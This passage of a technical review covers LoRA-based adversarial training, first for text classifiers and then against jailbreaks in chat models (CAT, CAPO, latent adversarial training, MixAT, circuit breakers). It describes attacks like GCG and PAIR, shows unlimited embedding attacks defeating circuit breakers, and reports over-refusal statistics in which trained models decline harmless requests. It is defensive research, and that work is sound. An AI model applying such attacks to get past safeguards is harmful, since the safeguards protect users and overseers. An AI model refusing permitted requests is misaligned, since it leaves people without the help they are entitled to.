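| BitFit | +16.0 | +11.2 | +12.8 | +11.3 |
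| Adapters | +13.3 | +9.4 | +9.8 | +6.2 |
| Full network | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works better when it can change only a few parameters, and that full fine-tuning overfits to the perturbed examples. But they compare only the gains in accuracy, without giving the accuracies before and after. Full fine-tuning may have gained less because it was already accurate.

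The small updates also raised accuracy more on clean text than on noisy text, widening the gap between the two. As a hypothetical example, if LoRA had started at 40% on clean text and 30% on text with replaced words, it would have ended at 63.6% and 48.8%. This looks more like better learning of the task than specific resistance to noise.

Undertraining could explain this pattern. In separate experiments with BERT on 5% of Banking77 (about 500 questions), LoRA reached 36.29% clean accuracy, compared with 58.69% for adapters. The perturbation raised LoRA's accuracy to 43.30%. With the full training set, the perturbation raised it only from 91.56% to 91.77%. Cohen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 throughout, which may have been too low for LoRA on so few examples. A higher rate or longer training might have given the same improvement without any perturbation.

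The perturbation is also too small to represent a change of words. Its length in a 768-dimensional embedding is at most 0.003, while two of BERT's word vectors start training about 0.8 apart, because their entries are drawn at random with a standard deviation of 0.02. Cohen and colleagues argue that edited sentences fall inside the region covered by training, but a region this small is unlikely to contain any other word.

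Cohen and colleagues' experiment with character noise supports this. On a task about the relationship between two words, training with embedding perturbations barely changed LoRA's accuracy on text with deleted characters, which was 60.84% with them and 60.67% without. They then trained partly on misspelled text, using the gradient to pick the most harmful single-character edit. This raised accuracy on text with deleted characters to 65.14% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

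### Later work and larger models

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, also found that embedding-space training is not enough. They studied search models, which rank results, and reward models, which score chatbot answers. Training these models against embedding perturbations or word swaps did not reliably protect them when an attacker inserted unrelated sentences. Combining several kinds of adversarial training worked better. They also warn that weak attacks can make these models look more robust than they are, and they allowed up to 512 rounds of edits in their own tests.

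Other recent work on LoRA addresses different threats. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues train LoRA to keep summaries stable when the prompt contains typos, synonyms or paraphrases. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) finds LoRA more robust than full fine-tuning against several backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. Neither result shows how well a small update would withstand a worst-case edit at test time.

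The accuracies from 2022 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because BERT and GPT-2 medium are far smaller than current chat models. The mismatch between embeddings and text is still relevant, since larger models also take discrete tokens as input, and small encoders remain useful for tasks like search and classification. But there is little reason to expect the ranking of methods to hold for chat models, where an attacker can write a new prompt and doesn't have to preserve the meaning of an existing text.

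## LoRA-based adversarial training of chat models against jailbreaks

Developers usually train a chat model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, so adversarial training starts from a model with some protection. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. The attacker has no perturbation budget, because a jailbreak can be much longer than the original request or worded completely differently, as long as it gets an answer the attacker can use.

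Researchers usually measure robustness to jailbreaks by the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Another language model normally judges the answers. A model that refused everything would have a perfect score of 0%, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with tests such as XSTest, which contains 250 harmless requests written for this purpose. Benchmarks of general ability include MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and MT-Bench, which scores open-ended answers.

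Most of the tests below use harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and include two attacks that adapt to the model under test. GCG adds a string of tokens to the request, and PAIR uses a second language model to reword it.

### The cost of searching over text

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced with HarmBench in 2024, runs GCG during training. Because text changes only in whole tokens, GCG has to run the model on many candidate texts to find the best one. R2D2 shortens the search to five steps, but each step still takes 513 forward passes and one backward pass, for a total of 2,570 passes per attacked prompt.

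Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturb the token embeddings. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), needs ten gradient steps, or 20 passes, per prompt. They count 165.6 million passes for a complete R2D2 training run, about 700 times as many as the 234,000 for CAT.

CAT's saving over R2D2 is much smaller in GPU time than in number of passes. For a 7-billion-parameter model, *MixAT* (2025) lists 128 A100-hours and $192 for R2D2, compared with 13 A100-hours and $20 for CAT. Most of R2D2's passes are forward passes on candidate texts, which a GPU can run in large batches, so counting passes probably exaggerates the saving.

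### Continuous adversarial training

Each harmful prompt $x$ in the training data comes with a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a safe answer $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The attack looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\;\log p\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta\big),$$

where $E(x)$ contains the embeddings of the prompt and $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th one. For the seven-billion-parameter models, $\epsilon$ is 5% to 7.5% of the average length of an embedding. As in text classifiers, such perturbed embeddings generally match no real text.

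Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p\big(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)+\log p\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{D_u}\Big[-\log p(y\mid x)\Big].$$

The first term makes the safe answer more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful one less likely. The third is a utility term, computed on ordinary conversations $D_u$, where $y$ is the normal answer. In practice the first two terms have a weight of 0.5. Training uses seven ordinary conversations for every harmful prompt. It updates only LoRA matrices, which Xhonneux and colleagues add to all linear layers of a frozen model compressed to four bits per weight.

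The second term can fall without limit. In an invented example with one-word answers, the attacked model gives the safe answer a probability of 0.2 and the harmful one 0.6, so the first two terms add up to 1.61 − 0.51 = 1.10. Training might change the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.01, reducing the total to −4.50. Reducing the harmful probability further to 0.001 would lower the loss by another 2.3, even though the model already refuses. In early experiments, models trained too far in this direction stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cut-off for each term, beyond which the term has almost no further effect.

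A variant called CAPO has such a limit built in and needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the adapted model under attack with the original model $p_0$ without an attack:

$$h=\log\frac{p(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad \text{loss}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 .$$

At $\beta=0.25$, the loss is lowest when $h=2$, where the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one are $e^2\approx7.4$ times those in the original model. Raising the odds further increases the loss.

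### Results for CAT and R2D2

The table gives Xhonneux and colleagues' main results. The last two columns are attack success rates, so lower is better. All figures are percentages except MT-Bench, which is out of 10. "Harmless" is the share of 40 simple requests, such as "Tell me a story", that the model answered.

| Model | Added training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
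| Phi-3-mini | None | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2B | None | 38.9 | 5.76 | 100 | 70.0 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 38.3 | 4.64 | 100 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 37.5 | 4.58 | 100 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100 | 17.5 | 77.5 |
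| Zephyr-7B | None | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100 | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 56.7 | 5.51 | 99.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5 | 0 | 60.0 |

CAT made GCG much less successful on every model, even though it never trained on text attacks. Its protection against PAIR, which rewords requests, was uneven. PAIR was as successful against Phi-3-mini after CAT as before, and nearly as successful against Mistral-7B. A reworded request may lie far outside the small region around the original embeddings that CAT covers.

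The perturbations are essential, since training with CAPO's loss but no attack changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, raising it on one model and lowering it on the other. A single attack step worked about as well as ten. With one-step CAPO, GCG's success rate on Gemma-2B fell to 7.5%, and the model's MMLU score fell by 2.5 points. One-step training therefore looks promising for LoRA on chat models, but this preliminary test covered only one model and one attack.

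Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest using embedding attacks as a proxy because they need less compute. However, their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was computed from just four models.

### Over-refusal and unreliable measurements

R2D2 refused more than half of the simple harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that these requests have the same imperative style as HarmBench's harmful ones, and that R2D2 had learned to refuse requests in that style. Standard tests of ability miss these refusals because they usually present MMLU questions without the chat format.

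The difference between R2D2 and CAT was smaller on other questions. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked the Zephyr models 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format, R2D2 refused 308 and CAT refused 217, while the original model refused none. *MixAT* reports that R2D2 answered 33.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, CAT 50.8%, and the original model 98.8%.

Measured attack success rates also vary widely between tests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against CAT and 60% against R2D2. *MixAT* tested the publicly released versions of both models and found the reverse, 42.5% for CAT and 7.5% for R2D2. Two further runs of PAIR against the same CAT model gave 17.5% and 5%. Each of these tests used only 40 harmful requests, so the margin of error at a 40% success rate is about 15 points even without differences between runs.

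The results also depend on which requests are used. On 40 harmful requests from XSTest instead of HarmBench, PAIR succeeded against R2D2 87.5% of the time and never against CAT. This supports the explanation that R2D2 had adapted to HarmBench's style.

### Why embedding perturbations help against text attacks

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study the question in a much simpler model. A transformer with one linear attention layer receives $N$ solved regression examples and predicts the answer to a new one. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, the attacker changes the last $M$ examples themselves, before the embedding layer, by up to $\rho$ each. For a simplified version of this training, Fu and Wang prove that the error under attack is at most

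$$\mathcal O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal O(1),$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger training perturbation lowers the bound, so training in embedding space can protect against changes to the input.

The bound gives little information about usefulness. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, predictions shrink to zero as $\epsilon$ grows if the embedding matrix stays fixed. A model that always predicts zero can't be attacked but is useless, much like a chat model that refuses everything. The constant term in the bound allows for this outcome.

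Based on this result, Fu and Wang proposed ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the variance of the singular values. They tested it on six chat models, applying LoRA to the embedding layer and the query and key matrices. The win rate in the table is the percentage of answers that a judge model prefers to those of an older reference model, corrected for length. GCG's success rates are also percentages.

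| Model | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT | GCG, original | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 | 84.6 | 12.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 | 74.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 41.0 | 23.6 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 | 11.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 | 71.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
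| Gemma-2B | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 | 41.8 | 18.0 | 16.0 |

CAT lowered the win rate by 14 to 75 points, far more than one would expect from the earlier MMLU scores. Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT balances robustness and utility better. The results on Vicuna and Llama-2 are consistent with this, but on Llama-3.1 ER-CAT lost 16 more points of win rate than CAT while improving robustness to GCG by one point.

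It is also unclear whether the penalty causes the improvements. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, and the lower weight alone could explain the better utility. Changing the penalty's strength fivefold had no consistent effect, possibly because the optimiser rescales the gradients. A run with a weight of 0.1 and no penalty would separate the two explanations.

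### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's internal activations instead of its input embeddings. Casper and colleagues used an untargeted version, in which the attack only steers the model away from the desired answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, steer it towards a specific harmful answer. If $f$ is the part of the network before the perturbation and $g$ the part after it, the attack minimises

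$$-\log p\big(\hat y\mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)-\log\Big(1-p\big(y\mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)\Big),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon .$$

The model's own loss has the same form with $y$ and $\hat y$ exchanged, plus a term that preserves its behaviour on ordinary conversations.

Perturbing several layers worked better than perturbing one, so Sheshadri and colleagues settled on four roughly evenly spaced layers (8, 16, 24 and 30 for Llama-2-7B). Each layer has its own perturbation limit $\epsilon$, chosen by a search. The attack changes activations only at prompt positions. The method determines where the perturbation goes, so it works with either LoRA or full-weight training.

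The adversarial training against jailbreaks combined latent and embedding perturbations. On Llama-3-8B, it reduced the success rate of PAIR from 8.9% to 3.3%, of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%, and of the most successful of the six attacks tested from 48.8% to 6.8%. MMLU dropped by 2.5 points, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Untargeted perturbations harmed general ability less but gave much weaker protection against two of the attacks, including GCG.

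The success rates depend heavily on the judge. PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3-8B was 54.0% with HarmBench's judge and 8.9% with the stricter StrongReject. The ranking of the training methods was similar with both judges. Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts that jailbroke the trained model through manual testing.

On Llama-2-7B, the combined method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

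Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, avoid searching for a perturbation. They argue that different jailbreaks work in the same way, by suppressing one direction in the model's activations, the refusal feature. If $r$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, removing it from an activation $h$ gives

$$h'=h-(h\cdot r)\,r .$$

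For example, if $h=(3,4)$ and $r=(0,1)$, removing the feature gives $(3,0)$. Training with the feature removed teaches the model to refuse without relying on it. Yu and colleagues report much better robustness on three models, with considerably less computation than earlier adversarial training. The method depends on their claim that attacks share a mechanism, so an attack that works differently might get past it.

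### MixAT

MixAT addresses CAT's weakness against reworded requests. For half of the training batches, it first replaces the harmful request with a persuasive paraphrase, then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings. The other half perturb the original request, as in CAT. If $\mathcal R(x)$ is the set of paraphrases, the attack covers

$$\{E(x')+\delta:\; x'\in\mathcal R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\}.$$

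A small perturbation around a paraphrase reaches regions that the same perturbation around the original request would miss. The paraphrases cost less than $1 per training run to produce.

*MixAT* tested each model with direct requests and six attack methods. In the table below, "any attack" is the percentage of requests for which at least one method succeeded. The LAT row for Zephyr-7B shows a re-trained model, while the one for Llama-3-8B shows the released version. MT-Bench scores here are out of 100.

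| Model | Added training | XSTest answered | MT-Bench | GCG | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 98.8 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 33.6 | 50.2 | 0 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 50.8 | 55.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | LAT | 38.4 | 54.4 | 20.0 | 52.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | Paraphrases only | 94.0 | 54.1 | 55.0 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 74.0 | 54.3 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
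| Llama-3-8B | None | 98.0 | 73.3 | 47.5 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 48.4 | 65.7 | 7.5 | 82.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | LAT | 63.6 | 67.3 | 0 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 40.0 | 55.6 | 22.5 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 98.8 | 85.4 | 70.0 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | CAT | 42.0 | 72.4 | 12.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MixAT | 47.2 | 70.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Combining paraphrases with embedding perturbations works better than using either alone. On Zephyr-7B, at least one attack succeeded for 70% of requests after training with CAT, which uses only embedding perturbations, and for 77.5% after training with only paraphrases. The rate was 15% with MixAT, which applies both to the same request, and 22.5% when training alternated between them. In a larger test of 240 requests that left out the GCG attack, attacks succeeded for 6.7% of requests with MixAT and 56.2% with CAT.

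The paper claims the best balance of robustness and utility, but this is harder to accept for Llama-3-8B, where MixAT refused 60% of the harmless XSTest requests. The released LAT model scored higher on XSTest and MT-Bench but gave weaker protection, though the researchers could not reproduce that model with the published code. Over-refusal also varies with the random seed. Three MixAT runs on Zephyr-7B answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of XSTest, although the any-attack score was 12.5% each time.

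Adversarial training has to recompute attacks as the model changes, just as it does for image classifiers. When MixAT generated all its attacks in advance on the original model, the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 55% on Llama-3-8B.

Training Zephyr-7B with MixAT took 8 A100-hours, less than with CAT, because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760, even though each step took about 50% longer. Adding GCG texts to a tenth of the training examples lowered the any-attack score to 7.5% but raised the cost from about $11 to $80.

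### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, use LoRA without generating any attacks. They assume that harmful answers depend on certain internal states, however the attacker worded the prompt, and train the model to leave those states. The training data consist of harmful texts $x_s$ and ordinary conversations $x_r$. With $h_0$ for the frozen model's activations and $h$ for those of the model with LoRA, the two losses are

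$$L_s=\max\big(0,\,\cos(h_0(x_s),\,h(x_s))\big),\qquad L_r=\lVert h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\rVert_2 .$$

The first loss, $L_s$, makes the activations for harmful text orthogonal to the original ones, so the model tends to produce a refusal or incoherent text. The second loss, $L_r$, keeps the activations for ordinary text unchanged. At the start of training, LoRA has not changed the model, so $L_s$ is 1 and $L_r$ is zero. The weight of $L_s$ then falls steadily from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/2$, while the weight of $L_r$ rises from zero to $\alpha/2$.

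The original results were strong. The last row averages ten tests, one of them without an attack.

| Test | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| GCG, % | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR, % | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Embedding attack, % | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
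| Average, % | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

On models of this size, circuit breakers preserved MT-Bench scores better than any of the adversarial training methods above, except LAT on Llama-3-8B. Zou and colleagues included XSTest in the ordinary conversations used for training, so XSTest results can't show whether circuit breakers cause over-refusal.

The embedding attack had no limit on how far it could move the embeddings, so a success rate of 9.6% was suspiciously low. Unlimited embedding attacks broke every model that Xhonneux and colleagues checked. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the attack and reached a 100% success rate. He cautions that the result may not hold for attackers who can only write text, but it means the harmful capability was still in the model.

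### Is LoRA enough?

It is hard to tell how much training only LoRA matrices reduces these models' robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues chose LoRA because full fine-tuning took too much computation, and *MixAT* followed their set-up. Neither paper compares LoRA with full-weight training or tests different ranks. Comparing their models with R2D2 would not isolate the effect of LoRA, because R2D2 also used a different attack and started from a Mistral model without chat training. A direct test would run CAT on one chat model at several ranks and with all weights trainable, tuning the learning rate for each.

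Low rank may be less of an obstacle for chat models than for image classifiers. A chat model can already refuse requests, and if Yu and colleagues are right that jailbreaks suppress a single direction, a small change to how the model uses that direction could have a large effect. An image classifier, by contrast, has to become less sensitive to many different pixel patterns.

Training even fewer parameters than LoRA seems to reduce robustness. *MixAT* tested two defences that only add a trained prompt to Llama-3-8B. With the released prompts, at least one attack succeeded for 100% of requests under one defence and 72.5% under the other, compared with 25% for MixAT.

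In these experiments, Zephyr-7B models trained and tested with the frozen backbone compressed to four bits per weight were more robust than uncompressed ones. Their any-attack scores (lower is better) were 67.5% compared with 90% for CAT, and 15% compared with 22.5% for MixAT. The published results may therefore slightly overstate the robustness of an uncompressed model.

LoRA also lets the defender adjust the balance after training by multiplying the update by a constant $\lambda$:

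$$W_0+\lambda BA .$$

In *MixAT*'s experiments on Zephyr-7B, a larger $\lambda$ made attacks less successful and lowered utility. Values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of MixAT's robustness with little loss of utility, while values above 1 caused heavy over-refusal.

All of these experiments use models that are small by the standards of 2026. Fu and Wang's models have two to eight billion parameters, and the largest model tested in *MixAT* has 32 billion.
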